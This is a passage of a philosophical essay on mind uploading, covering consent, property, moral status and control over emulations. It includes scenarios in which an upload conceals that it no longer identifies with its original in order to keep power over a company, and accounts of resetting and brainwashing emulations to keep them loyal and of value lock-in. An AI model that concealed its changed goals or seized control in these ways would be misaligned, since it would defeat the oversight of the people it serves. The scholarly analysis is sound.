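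This account describes recognition well, but it fits destructive scanning better than harmless scanning. The search for a new Dalai Lama begins after the old one has died, so the child never has to live alongside him. After a harmless scan, Mira would still be alive, and her friends would find it difficult to treat the upload as Mira while she was telling them that it wasn't.

The account has more trouble when a community is mistaken. Woike and colleagues begin their paper with Arnaud du Tilh, who impersonated a Frenchman called Martin Guerre and for three years lived with his wife and children and held his property. Several villagers confirmed that he was Guerre. Then the real Guerre came home from the war and faced him in court, and du Tilh was hanged in front of Guerre's house in September 1560. If being Martin Guerre were only a matter of local recognition, du Tilh would have been Guerre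 until the trial, and the returning soldier would not have been. But the court treated the question of who Guerre was as already settled, and punished du Tilh for deceiving people about it.

A social constructionist can reply that the villagers' rule was that Martin was the man who had left for the war, and that they applied it wrongly. This is sensible, but it makes the rule more important than the recognition, and whether du Tilh satisfied the rule depended on where he had been, not on what anybody thought. Bamford and Danaher themselves mention wrongly convicted people. The conviction changes how others treat such a man, and eventually how he sees himself. But he still didn't commit the crime, and a court that clears him is correcting an error.

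Uploads are harder to judge than impostors because no community has an agreed rule for them. Suppose that after a destructive scan Mira's daughter accepts the upload as her mother and the bank does not. Bamford and Danaher allow different people to hold contradictory ideas of the same person, so they can say that Mira's social identity is divided. That seems accurate, but it doesn't help the bank decide what to do or tell Mira before the scan whether she will survive it. The Tibetan searchers use the dough balls to settle such deadlocks. A court could likewise rule on the account, but not on whether Mira had survived.

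Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to take their own theory. Bamford holds that there are only beliefs about which person a given human being is, and no further truth about the matter. Danaher thinks social conditions matter more than philosophers have realised, but that the theory may leave out something important about identity.

Danaher's caution seems right. Suppose that after the harmless scan, Mira's family comes to prefer the upload, which is more patient than she is and never forgets a birthday. Within a year they call it Mira and refer to her as "the woman at the house". Bamford could still count her own belief that she is Mira, since he includes a person's idea of herself among the ideas that make up her identity, but she would be outnumbered. It is far easier to believe that her family has stopped treating her as Mira than that she has stopped being Mira.

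## Whether being the same person gives anyone authority over the upload

When the upload objects that a different person agreed to the computing schedule, Mira can answer that the upload is the same person and is complaining about its own decision. But if the upload then asks for half the house, she may say that it is somebody else. The company may say that it doesn't matter who the upload is, because the company made it.

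These claims to authority rely on three arguments:

- "It is me, so my consent covers it."
- "It is me, so it owns what I own."
- "It is not me, I made it, so it is mine."

No one can consistently use all three arguments, because the ones about consent and property work only if the upload is the same person as the original, while the one about having made the upload works only if it is someone else.

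### Consenting for the upload

Suppose that after the harmless scan, Mira signs a form at home that allows the company to pause the upload every night. Her argument is:

1. Mira agrees to the nightly pause.
2. The upload is Mira.
3. If a person freely agrees to something, nobody wrongs her by doing it.
4. So the company doesn't wrong the upload by pausing it.

The premise about free agreement is roughly right, if the person understands what she is agreeing to. Most theories of identity reject the claim that the upload is Mira while she is still at home, but suppose it is true. Identity is symmetric, so if being the same person lets Mira sign for the upload, it also lets the upload sign for Mira. The upload could then authorise a surgeon to operate on her knee again. Mira would object that nobody had asked her, and the upload could make the same objection about the form.

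The argument also implies that one person is agreeing to the pause and refusing it at the same time. When people change their minds, we normally go by their latest answer, but here neither answer is later. Calling the upload a descendant doesn't help Mira's case either, because she and the upload both descend from the woman who lay down in the scanner, and neither descends from the other.

Mira therefore needs another reason why she may decide for the upload when it may not decide for her. Coming first doesn't give her that authority. If the upload is Mira, it has lived through the same fifty years. If it isn't, she came first only in the way an older sister does, and older sisters can't sign consent forms for younger ones. Parents can sign for small children, but mainly because small children can't make such decisions themselves, and the upload wakes up with the judgement of a 50-year-old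 woman.

If authority over the upload came from owning the hardware, the company would usually have it rather than Mira. But owning hardware doesn't give anyone the right to consent for the person who depends on it. A hospital that owns a patient's ventilator can set visiting hours, but it can't agree to an experiment on the patient's behalf. And if Mira's right to consent for the upload rested on ownership, she would lose it when the upload bought its own machine, even though neither of them had become a different person.

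Legal registration is more promising, because the law can create new authority. A registry could name Mira as the person whose signature counts, and banks would need something like this once two people answered to her name. This would settle who manages Mira's affairs, but not who decides for the upload. Courts do appoint guardians for adults, but normally because those adults can't decide for themselves, and they expect guardians to act in the adults' interests. A law that permanently put a capable adult under someone else's authority would need a justification beyond Mira's entry in the registry.

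So only the upload seems able to give consent for itself. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose a similar principle for digital minds in general. They write that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

### Consent given before the scan

Consent that Mira gives before the scan seems stronger, because she is the source of both minds and the upload will remember giving it. The philosopher Anders Sandberg raised a difficult case of this kind in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. An emulation might volunteer for a very painful or even lethal experiment, on the understanding that the researchers would delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. Sandberg leaves open whether this would be moral. The copy in pain would remember agreeing to the experiment but might beg the researchers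 to stop.

People already face a version of this problem with advance directives, in which they say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student found remarkably cheerful. Dworkin supposes that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening condition she developed once she had dementia. He argues that doctors should respect it even though she enjoys her life, because it expresses her view of what would make her life as a whole good, and she can no longer form or revise such a view.

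Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to Margo as she is now, a contented woman. People sign directives without knowing what dementia will be like, and Margo may no longer care about the life story that her directive was supposed to protect. Dresser had also used Parfit's work to question whether a patient with severe dementia is still the person who signed the directive.

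Neither position gives Mira what she wants. For Dworkin, the directive has authority because Margo can no longer make such decisions. Patients who can still decide can revoke their directives, and an upload that has thought about the nightly pauses and rejects them is like one of these patients. So even if the upload is numerically identical to Mira, her earlier consent no longer holds once the upload objects.

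Some commitments are supposed to bind people even if they later object. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asked to be released, because he expected the Sirens to take away his judgement for a short time. The upload's objection, however, may be its settled opinion. A promise is a better comparison, since people can owe what they promised even after they change their minds. But English and American courts rarely force anyone to do personal work she has promised, and usually make her pay compensation instead. If the upload is Mira and breaks her promise, it may owe somebody money, but that doesn't give anyone a right to decide how its mind will run.

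*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) describes the same problem in research. It reports that many scientists think they could limit an emulation's power by giving it goals that the original person valued. But the emulation might later quit because it no longer saw the value of the project, and the paper raises the question of whether terminating it would then be ethical. The original scientist's enthusiasm would explain why everyone had expected the upload to stay, but it would not make it acceptable to delete the upload for quitting.

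The disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser matters more if the upload can't decide for itself. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Suppose Mira has asked the company to delete her upload if it is badly impaired, and it wakes up unable to follow a conversation but delighted by music. If the scan was destructive and the upload is Mira, Dworkin's argument supports deleting it. The argument is much weaker after a harmless scan, because Mira is still living the life whose character she wanted to protect, and on most theories of identity the contented life the company would end is not hers.

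### Mira's house, marriage, debts and vote

The upload has more to gain than Mira from the argument that it owns what she owns. If the upload is Mira, and Mira owns the house, then the upload owns the house. But the woman who was copied is also Mira, so she owns it too, and we can't tell from the argument which of them may sell it.

As of October 2026, no country appears to have a law on the standing of brain emulations. The nearest rules are laws passed by Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, which deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. Neither mentions emulations, so a court there would have to decide whether a copy of a human brain counts as artificial intelligence. In most other places, a court would probably start by treating the upload as software and data on somebody's machine. Treated that way, it couldn't own a house, marry, borrow money or vote,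 even if philosophers agreed that it was Mira.

A legislature that wanted to change this could treat Mira and her upload as one legal person with two minds. It could instead make them two successors who divide what she had, or name one of them as the heir who takes everything. Suppose that Mira has a husband, Paul, a house worth £600,000 and a debt of £200,000. After a harmless scan, the results would be roughly these:

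| | One shared legal person | Two successors | One heir, the woman at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Both own all of it | £300,000 each | She keeps it |
| Marriage | One marriage, which either can end | Paul has two wives | She stays married; the upload is single |
| Debts | Both owe all of them, including new ones | £100,000 each | She owes £200,000 |
| Vote | One between them | One each | She keeps hers; the upload inherits none |

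Treating Mira and the upload as one legal person fits best with the belief that the upload is Mira. This might work for her designs and the name of her practice, since Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could share intellectual property or a reputation. It works badly for the house, because a sole owner can sell without asking anyone, so the upload could sell it without Mira knowing. A law that required both signatures would prevent this, but only by treating them as two people. The upload could also borrow money for faster machines and leave Mira to repay it, or divorce Paul without telling her. If the two voted for different parties, there would be no way to tell which vote was Mira's.

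Before making that proposal, Shulman and Bostrom were less sure how to count copies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Even if philosophers leave that question open, a bank has to answer it when two people with the same name give it opposite instructions.

When there are two successors, the share each receives depends on how the law counts any further copies. If the upload made three copies of itself and the house were divided equally among all five claimants, Mira's share would fall from £300,000 to £120,000. The law could instead divide property by branches, as some inheritance rules do among grandchildren. Mira would then keep her half, and the four uploads would have £75,000 each. Sandberg asks what should happen to inactive backup copies. If a stored file could own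 part of a house, people could increase their side's share by saving more files.

The bank also has an interest in how the debts are divided, because it lent money to one architect with one income, and half the loan would now depend on a mind that the company can switch off. The law could make each successor liable for the full amount, but then Mira might have to pay the upload's half. Guilt is even harder to divide. If Mira had committed fraud before the copying, it would be strange to give each successor half of her sentence. Sandberg asks whether every copy would be culpable for what the person did before being copied.

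Paul has a say too, because marriage requires his consent. Most legal systems also wouldn't allow him two wives. He promised to stay with Mira, and can reasonably deny that he promised the same to every mind that remembers the wedding.

If each copy could vote, somebody could win an election by making enough copies, which Sandberg compares to stuffing a ballot box. Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy will have to either regulate their creation or give up the principle of one person, one vote.

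Naming the woman at home as the only heir avoids most of these problems. It resembles Hanson's arrangement, in which the lawyer keeps whatever can't be duplicated. The law would have to keep the debts with the property, or people could leave their debts to an upload and keep the house. Mira can also settle the matter before the scan, because the house is hers to give away. The objection to prior consent doesn't apply, because she would be deciding that the upload inherits nothing, not what it must do. But the upload would start life with an adult's needs and no money, so whoever chose to create it should at least support it until it could earn a living.

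A destructive scan changes who loses out. If the law then named the upload as heir because it was Mira, the upload would keep her house and debts, and Paul would be married to someone who could no longer come home. Mira's daughter might never inherit anything, since the upload could outlive the daughter.

The upload's claim to a vote need not depend much on whether it is Mira. Nobody inherits a vote, and Mira has hers because she is an adult citizen who has to live under the laws. An upload living under the same laws has a similar reason to want a say, so it could deserve its own vote even if it had no claim to her house.

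### Owning what one has made

A sponsor who wants to own the upload will do better to deny that it is Mira and argue as follows:

1. The upload is a new being.
2. The sponsor made it.
3. Whoever makes something owns it.
4. So the sponsor owns the upload.

If the upload is a new being, it never agreed to the scan or to the company's terms. A sponsor that claims to own the upload because it isn't Mira can't then cite Mira's signed consent when the upload objects.

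It is also unclear whether the sponsor made the upload. The company traced the neurons and built the machines, but the upload's skill as an architect and its dislike of cruelty come from Mira's life. Gizmodo noted in its report of Sandberg's remarks that people might dispute who owned a brain scan. Mira, the company and an outside sponsor could all have reasonable claims to the file, but those claims don't necessarily extend to the mind that runs from it.

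If an upload has the moral status of a person, its maker wouldn't own it, even if nobody disputed who the maker was. Parents make their children and don't own them. A sponsor who paid for the upload and chose its features wouldn't own it either, just as a couple who pay a clinic to select an embryo don't own the child.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that beings who deserve different moral consideration must differ in some relevant way, and that an AI could be like us in every relevant way. They also think that making a mind creates duties, so we would probably owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes their view that someone with complete power over a simulated being and its world would have "the obligations of a god".

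The sponsor could reply that these duties are owed only to beings that matter morally, and that nobody knows whether an upload does. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Live Science that we should assume an emulated mouse may feel as much as a real mouse, and that it would be better to assume emulated people have rights even if we have doubts. In his blog post *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, he adds that once people have decided something doesn't matter morally, they have a motive not to change their minds, because doing so would be painful.

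The main difficulty with this argument is that caution can mean giving uploads money that living people need. Someone who is almost certain that uploads feel nothing could reasonably object to that. Living people could lose a lot, because digital minds may need few resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a month's energy for one human could support ten digital minds for a year, there would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy was scarce. Uncertainty therefore seems a poor reason to give uploads equal shares of everything. It is a much better reason to avoid hurting them or deleting one that asks to go on living, since these precautions will often take few resources.

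Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. On this view, it doesn't matter to the status of Mira's upload that a company started it on a computer. A biological theorist can accept this argument but say that it doesn't apply to the upload, because the upload has no conscious experience. If we assume that the upload is conscious, an opponent needs a different reply.

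Relationships might give a person higher moral status than their upload. Bostrom and Shulman mention the view that a being's relationships can raise its moral status, which would explain why human babies matter more than their mental abilities alone would suggest. Perhaps people owe more to members of the human community than to machines. But Mira's upload has a daughter who phones it, so this view could easily count in the upload's favour. Equal status also doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. Parents may favour their own children over strangers who matter just as much, and a state could limit the political power of copies that someone had made illegally.

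A critic could accept all this and conclude that nobody should make uploads. Sandberg observes that anyone with access to the system running an emulation could erase or change it, and that the emulation might have no control over the hardware it needs to survive. Chomanski adds that adults often choose to depend on others, as airline passengers depend on the pilot, but an emulation can't agree to its dependence before it exists.

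Chomanski tests this objection by imagining a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would carry a device that allowed a man called Balthasar to alter its personality or kill it. Balthasar could accept the offer if everyone always did what justice required, because he would never abuse the device, but accepting would clearly be wrong if people were selfish and enjoyed cruelty. Chomanski concludes that the main issue is what institutions can do to restrain the people in charge, and he prefers several competing institutions to a central one. This is a good reply to the claim that making dependent minds is always wrong. It doesn't support ownership, since Balthasar may accept the offer only if he will put the child's claims before his own interests.

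### Making an upload that wants to serve

A sponsor could try to avoid these conflicts by changing what the upload wants. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that does this to Emma, an emulation that combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Engineers deceive her about where she is to see how she will behave. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They use fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts, until she deeply holds the company's values and they feel like her own. Finally, they give her an aversion to reflecting on her values.

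Bradley and Saad describe ten ways the company may wrong Emma. It may create her wrongfully, destroy her copies, make her suffer, deceive her, brainwash her, watch her constantly, exploit her labour, confine her, stunt her abilities, and deny her a political voice. They don't think shaping a mind ethically is impossible, or that every emulation would go through all of this. Their argument also doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. They argue that even a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's would make her treatment hard to justify, since we don't let airlines impose anything like that risk on their passengers.

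The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that a less careful competitor would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't generally excuse a wrong. They quote Schwitzgebel's example of a man who can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he supported her pay rise. They add that if every company used the excuse about competitors, that would help create the race the excuse describes.

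A reply that is harder to answer is that serving doesn't wrong a being who wants above all to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss Steve Petersen's "Person-o-matic", an imagined machine that makes people to order. Petersen argues that using it to make willing servants would be permissible. Bostrom and Shulman also think that designing an AI to have particular motivations isn't generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be. Nobody chooses their first desires, so it isn't obvious why getting them from an engineer should be worse than getting them from evolution and one's parents.

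Bradley and Saad answer that Emma's makers have to train her over a long period, changing her values as she acquires them, because they can't write those values at the start. Mira's upload is a clearer case, because it wakes up with the values of a woman of 50. If the company trained it to love filing invoices, it would be replacing an architect's ambitions. The upload's gratitude afterwards would prove no more than that of someone who had been brainwashed. Consent beforehand would count for more, but Bradley and Saad point out that a person's mind may change so much during such a process that she agrees at one stage but not at another.

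The company could avoid this objection by editing the file before starting the upload. The upload would then wake up already loving invoices, and nobody would have lost her values while she was running. Mira could complain that the company had misused her scan, but it is harder to say what the upload could complain about. Bradley and Saad would answer that a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them. That seems right, and it limits what the company gains from the editing. An upload that is allowed to reflect may decide that it has spent long enough on invoices and leave. If the company blocks reflection, as Emma's makers do, it wrongs the upload, even if the upload loves invoices.

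Instead of editing anyone, the company could scan volunteers until it found an unusually compliant one, then run thousands of copies of her. Each copy could consent sincerely, based on values nobody had tampered with. Bostrom and Shulman think informed consent isn't reliable protection here, because demand for compliant workers could turn one such person into an enormous exploited underclass. The law could set minimum conditions for all uploads without denying that the copies had consented, just as minimum-wage laws protect people who would have agreed to work for less.

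## How copying and control distribute power

Minimum conditions for uploads would offer little protection unless somebody could enforce them against the people who run the machines. Those people can do things to an upload that nobody can do to a biological person, regardless of what the law says or who the upload thinks it is.

### Six levers and who holds them

An upload thinks only while a computer runs it, so anyone who can stop the program can stop the mind. If the company paused Mira's upload in the middle of a sentence and restarted it a year later, the upload would finish the sentence.

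The operator can also set the upload's speed. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulations, or "ems", Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, for speeds from about a million times slower than a human brain to a million times faster. Running Mira's upload at a thousandth of human speed would be cheap but would leave it helpless. If it sued the company and the case took a year, it would have less than nine hours of its own time to prepare. Sandberg, in his remarks to Gizmodo, asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with everyone else.

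Making another upload takes only a second machine and a copy of the file. The operator can also save the upload's state and load it again later. The restored upload lacks everything it learned or decided after the save. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an operator could undo a single conversation. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon remarked that Big Brother could use such restarts to keep a person's goals the way Big Brother wanted them.

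Whoever can copy and delete uploads can also choose which copies continue. Suppose the company trains a hundred copies of Mira's upload in different ways, keeps the one that complains least, and deletes the others. It has shaped the survivor's character without editing its code. Shulman imagines editing the code directly to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences, and expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. An editor would therefore need to be free to delete many failed copies.

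| Lever | If Mira owns the machines | If the company owns the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Run or stop | Mira | The company |
| Set the speed | Mira, as far as she can afford | The company |
| Copy | Mira, and the company if it kept the scan | The company |
| Restore a saved state | Mira | The company |
| Choose which copies continue | Mira, for the copies on her machines | The company |
| Edit | Mira, if she can hire engineers | The company |

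Copying is the exception because it depends on who has the file. Mira can't tell from her own computer whether the company kept another copy and is running it elsewhere.

The upload has none of these forms of control unless it owns its machine or controls the passwords. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* favours giving an upload strong encryption, a device that reports its location, and a way to erase itself if somebody steals it. Encryption protects a stored file, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to run it, and the computer's owner can then read it. Self-erasure doesn't help if the thief has already made a backup.

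A person could also set terms before anyone ran her file. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, a man announces the conditions on which strangers may start copies of him. They mustn't torture a copy, and they must let it contact outsiders. If it owes a debt for being started, they must free it unless it can reasonably hope to pay the debt off. Such terms work best if a copy that refuses to cooperate is worthless to whoever runs it. But an operator who can restore the same copy a thousand times, and try a different threat or lie each time, may find one that gets it to cooperate.

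### When sponsor and upload disagree about who it is

How much these levers matter depends partly on whether the sponsor thinks the two are the same person, and whether the upload does.

| | The upload identifies with the sponsor | The upload sees itself as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The sponsor regards the upload as herself** | They share power, and each may feel entitled to all of it | The sponsor gives power to a mind that no longer claims to be her |
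| **The sponsor regards the upload as someone else** | The upload thinks somebody else has its life | They are employer and worker, or owner and slave |

Suppose Mira and her upload both say "that's me". She gives it her passwords and the right to sign contracts for her architecture practice, and in busy weeks it makes temporary copies of itself. Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person* considers whether a temporary copy that helps a permanent version and then retires is being treated unfairly. The arrangement is better for the copy if it counts the permanent version's future as its own. With these copies, Mira could do the work of twenty architects, which would put her competitors at a disadvantage. But she and the upload have no way to settle a disagreement. If she wants to close the practice and the upload wants to expand it, whichever is faster will usually act first, because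 each has the passwords and believes the practice is hers.

If an upload and the person it was copied from don't identify with each other, they could have an ordinary working relationship. In *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats control of a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and defines a slave as someone whose rights to all three belong to somebody else. So an upload could take orders at work but keep its wages and have legal protection from pain.

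Hanson was answering the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. Caplan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't protect them.
2. Humans will at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in.
3. Morality and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that he doesn't know how much she can do.
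4. Copying removes this ignorance, because he can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve.
5. So owners will generally enslave their ems.

Owners could also choose whom to copy. In an earlier post on Econlib (2016), Caplan asks why they wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time and never complain. He doubts that ems would be conscious, and says this would be a great outcome for humanity if they aren't. We have assumed that Mira's upload is conscious, and in that case the outcome would be horrible.

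Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, objected that the test with a few dozen copies works only if jobs stay much the same. He added that an owner who checks on fast workers once a day may see them only every three or four years of their time, about as often as anyone could check on sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. This objection is good for work that requires judgement but much weaker for routine work such as filing invoices. A commenter on another of Hanson's posts, *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, wrote that a photocopier for dairy cows would make people treat cows even worse, and an owner who can replace any worker instantly similarly has little reason to bargain with her.

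The upload may instead identify with a sponsor who doesn't identify with it. Mira regards the upload as an assistant she bought, but it believes that it is Mira and owns the house. She can exploit this by telling it that finishing the drawings tonight will save the practice. If its enthusiasm fades, she can restore it to its saved state from the first evening, when it was most eager to help. But if it escaped, it might try to take back the life it remembers, as Wyeth warned.

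### Handing power to someone else

A sponsor is least likely to prepare for the remaining case, in which she believes the upload is her but the upload decides it isn't. Suppose the law lets uploads own property. Viktor controls a shipping company and is certain that his upload will be him. After a harmless scan, he transfers his voting shares, his passwords and the machines to the upload unconditionally. He would have signed a contract with a new manager or set up a trust for his children, but signing a contract with himself seems silly to him.

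A faithful upload will agree with Viktor when it wakes, so a test that evening would find nothing wrong. Trouble is more likely after the upload has had time to think, which could be soon. At a thousand times human speed, it would have about 82 years to think in 30 days. By the time the lawyers finish registering the shares, the upload may see Viktor as a distant ancestor and no longer identify as him.

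What Anton does next depends on which of Viktor's values he has kept, and on whether those values refer to Viktor or to whoever holds them. If Viktor was scrupulous about other people's property, Anton may be too. Anton thought the shares were his while he believed he was Viktor. Now he thinks he received them by mistake, so he offers to return them or to run the company as Viktor wishes. In that case, Viktor is better off because Anton has stopped identifying with him.

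But perhaps Viktor built the company because he wanted to be in charge. Anton wants that too, and if Viktor asks for the company back, he will face a rival who is just as determined and has decades more experience. Or Anton may have lost interest in ships and want to sell the fleet to pay for something Viktor would detest. An upload that still called itself Viktor could also fight to keep the company or sell the fleet, and might feel even more entitled to do so.

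Anton also has a reason to keep quiet. If banks and managers obey him because they think he is Viktor, he could lose a great deal by saying he isn't. Outsiders might never learn that he had changed his mind, particularly after a destructive scan, which would leave no Viktor to question him.

Viktor is in danger mainly because his own belief persuaded him to give up all control. He could have transferred the shares a few at a time, or asked somebody he trusted to keep the power to stop the machines. But that power isn't much use against a mind that lives through nearly three years every day, since it could do a lot of damage in a single day. Limiting the upload to human speed would have helped more. Viktor would have had months or years to notice it changing, and the limit would have protected him whether or not the upload still called itself Viktor.

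Viktor could also restore the upload every month to its state on the first evening, so that he always dealt with someone who said "I am Viktor". At a thousand times human speed, each restoration would erase about 82 years of experience. If Viktor still believed the upload was him, he would have to regard those as years of his own life.

### Armies from a saved state

Governments could use the same method to get loyal servants. In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagines testing one emulation exhaustively, with staged situations and direct observation of its software, until the testers are sure what it is loyal to. They then save it and make as many copies as they need. Each copy works for a short time, then a fresh one replaces it before its opinions can change. Shulman thinks a government could fill an entire army, bureaucracy and police force this way, with perhaps one copy to watch every other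 resident. It could use them to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a liberal constitution, or to make a tyranny permanent.

This requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a "superorganism". The members might believe, as Parfit's view allows, that they survive in one another in the way that matters, but they don't have to. If a soldier would die for her country, a hundred million copies of her might each do the same, as long as other copies remained to carry on her projects. So the army could include both people like Mira and people like Tomas, if they cared enough about the cause.

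Shulman also argues that competition would favour such copies:

1. Copies that accept deletion are more productive. A firm can save a worker at her sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete it afterwards. It can also try out thousands of training methods and keep only the best result.
2. As long as emulations earn more than their hardware costs, it pays to make more of them, so their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running.
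3. At that point, even a modestly more productive group can outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that depend on wages and want to go on living can't afford to.
4. So without regulation, groups that accept deletion will come to make up most of the population.

Hanson also expects similar short-lived workers. His "spurs" might exist for only a couple of subjective hours, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. A country could ban the practice, but Shulman thinks it might then fall behind countries that allowed it, since an economy of emulations might double every few weeks.

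Superorganisms would also fight differently. Shulman describes two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. If the attacker were an ordinary society, each citizen would face a 90 percent chance of death. The members of a superorganism might see the loss as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement. If they doubled their numbers every month after the war, they would recover their original population in less than four months.

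Saved states could also help keep the peace. Two rival countries could send joint teams of uploaded inspectors into each other's territory. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier state would ensure that they took home no secrets except evidence of a violation, a guarantee that biological inspectors can't offer.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that cooperation is valuable but doubts that sharing values is an efficient way to get it. Families and small teams often share values closely, but nations seldom do, and people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that anyone can paste into a large mind. If values are instead mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, keeping them the same in a billion workers could take a lot of resources.

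Restoring workers also makes it harder to learn from them. Copies that do different jobs become good at different things, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A company that kept restarting the same all-rounder might lose to a rival with specialists. Hanson adds that evolution and culture have already made people quite good at loyal teamwork, so making them even more loyal and cooperative would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

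Hanson thinks property and contracts would bring most of the gains Shulman describes. An em could agree before the copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, though he thinks much less strongly than a superorganism would. He doesn't explain what should happen when a copy reaches the end and changes its mind, which is when a contract signed before the copying is weakest.

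Hanson's reply is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but less so about guards. Most work changes over time, and he later argued in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that replacing today's workers with copies from generations ago would be ruinously expensive, because the old copies would know only how to do the old jobs. Guarding a door changes much less than designing a computer, however, and a tyrant needs loyalty most from his guards. A reply to that post also suggested resetting the minds while keeping the results of their research, which would reduce the cost.

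Hanson makes an exception for a world government, or for any place so easy to defend that it has no serious rivals, because it could be wasteful and still survive. Even there, a uniform army would have a weakness, because an argument that persuaded one guard to turn against the government would probably persuade them all.

### Minds in storage

A government without rivals might want its values to outlast everyone alive. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve such values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution for the purpose and let it defend itself. They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They focus mostly on newly designed AI because they expect it to arrive before emulations, and because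 copies of a human being would drift and might fight over their own interests, but they also consider storing human minds as one method.

They point out that writing preserves too little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. If an institution had stored their minds, it could start them up and ask.

Storing the data accurately is the easier part. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the institution can cut the chance of error to about 0.03 percent by keeping three copies and going by the majority, or to about 0.001 percent with five. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world protects the data against local disasters.

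Learning can change a mind even if the computer makes no mistakes, and this is harder to prevent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest starting a fresh copy for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Since even this information might sway the copy, the institution could give several copies the same facts in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. It could also ask less-informed copies to check the better-informed ones. If a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's thinking and was sure that copy had broken a rule the original person never wanted broken, the institution would have reason to suspect drift.

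This check could block moral progress as well as corruption. If a slave owner had stored himself in 1800, his fresh copies might veto every later copy that had come to see slavery as wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can block changes that come from reflection as well as changes that almost nobody would want.

Whether a mind that is always reset can reflect depends on what happens to its conclusions. Suppose Mira's city stores her scan and uses it to settle building-code disputes for ten thousand years. For each dispute, officials start a fresh upload, explain the case and what has changed since her time, record the verdict and delete the upload. One afternoon, an upload hears how people now live and decides that a principle it has always held is wrong. On Frankfurt's account, it has reflected, even though it had only an afternoon.

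But the next upload will believe in the principle again. It and the thousand after it may all go through the same argument and reach the same conclusion. Each can reflect for an afternoon but can't live by what it decides, and nobody who lasts from one case to the next learns anything. The officials will have kept Mira's opinions from the day of the scan without keeping her judgement.

They could change this by letting each upload read the earlier verdicts, as judges read precedents, and by letting the uploads vote to replace the stored file with a later version. This would allow something much more like reflection from case to case, but would make the city less stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in ways it approves of, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. They also describe the opposite policy,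 in which an institution trains weak AI systems to recognise troubling arguments so that its other minds never encounter them. A city that did this would be asking for Mira's opinion after making sure she couldn't change her mind. They note that resetting human minds in these ways would also raise severe ethical problems.

Temporary copies can also help with reflection. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines people sending out copies of themselves to study a philosophical question from different angles and report back.

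### Whether a powerful upload would be kind

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth hopes that an all-powerful upload would guard its original and give her protections and privileges, which he expects it would choose carefully and somewhat wisely. But the upload would still be making the choices, and Mira might end up like an elderly parent in an excellent nursing home that she had no say in choosing.

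The hope also covers only how an upload treats its original. A commenter on the post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and religious ancestors who wanted communities where nobody could disagree. Uploads of people like these might be devoted to their originals and still be terrible for everyone else. Wyeth replied that he had in mind uploading more than ten people at first, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent uploads could band together and enforce rules as people do now.

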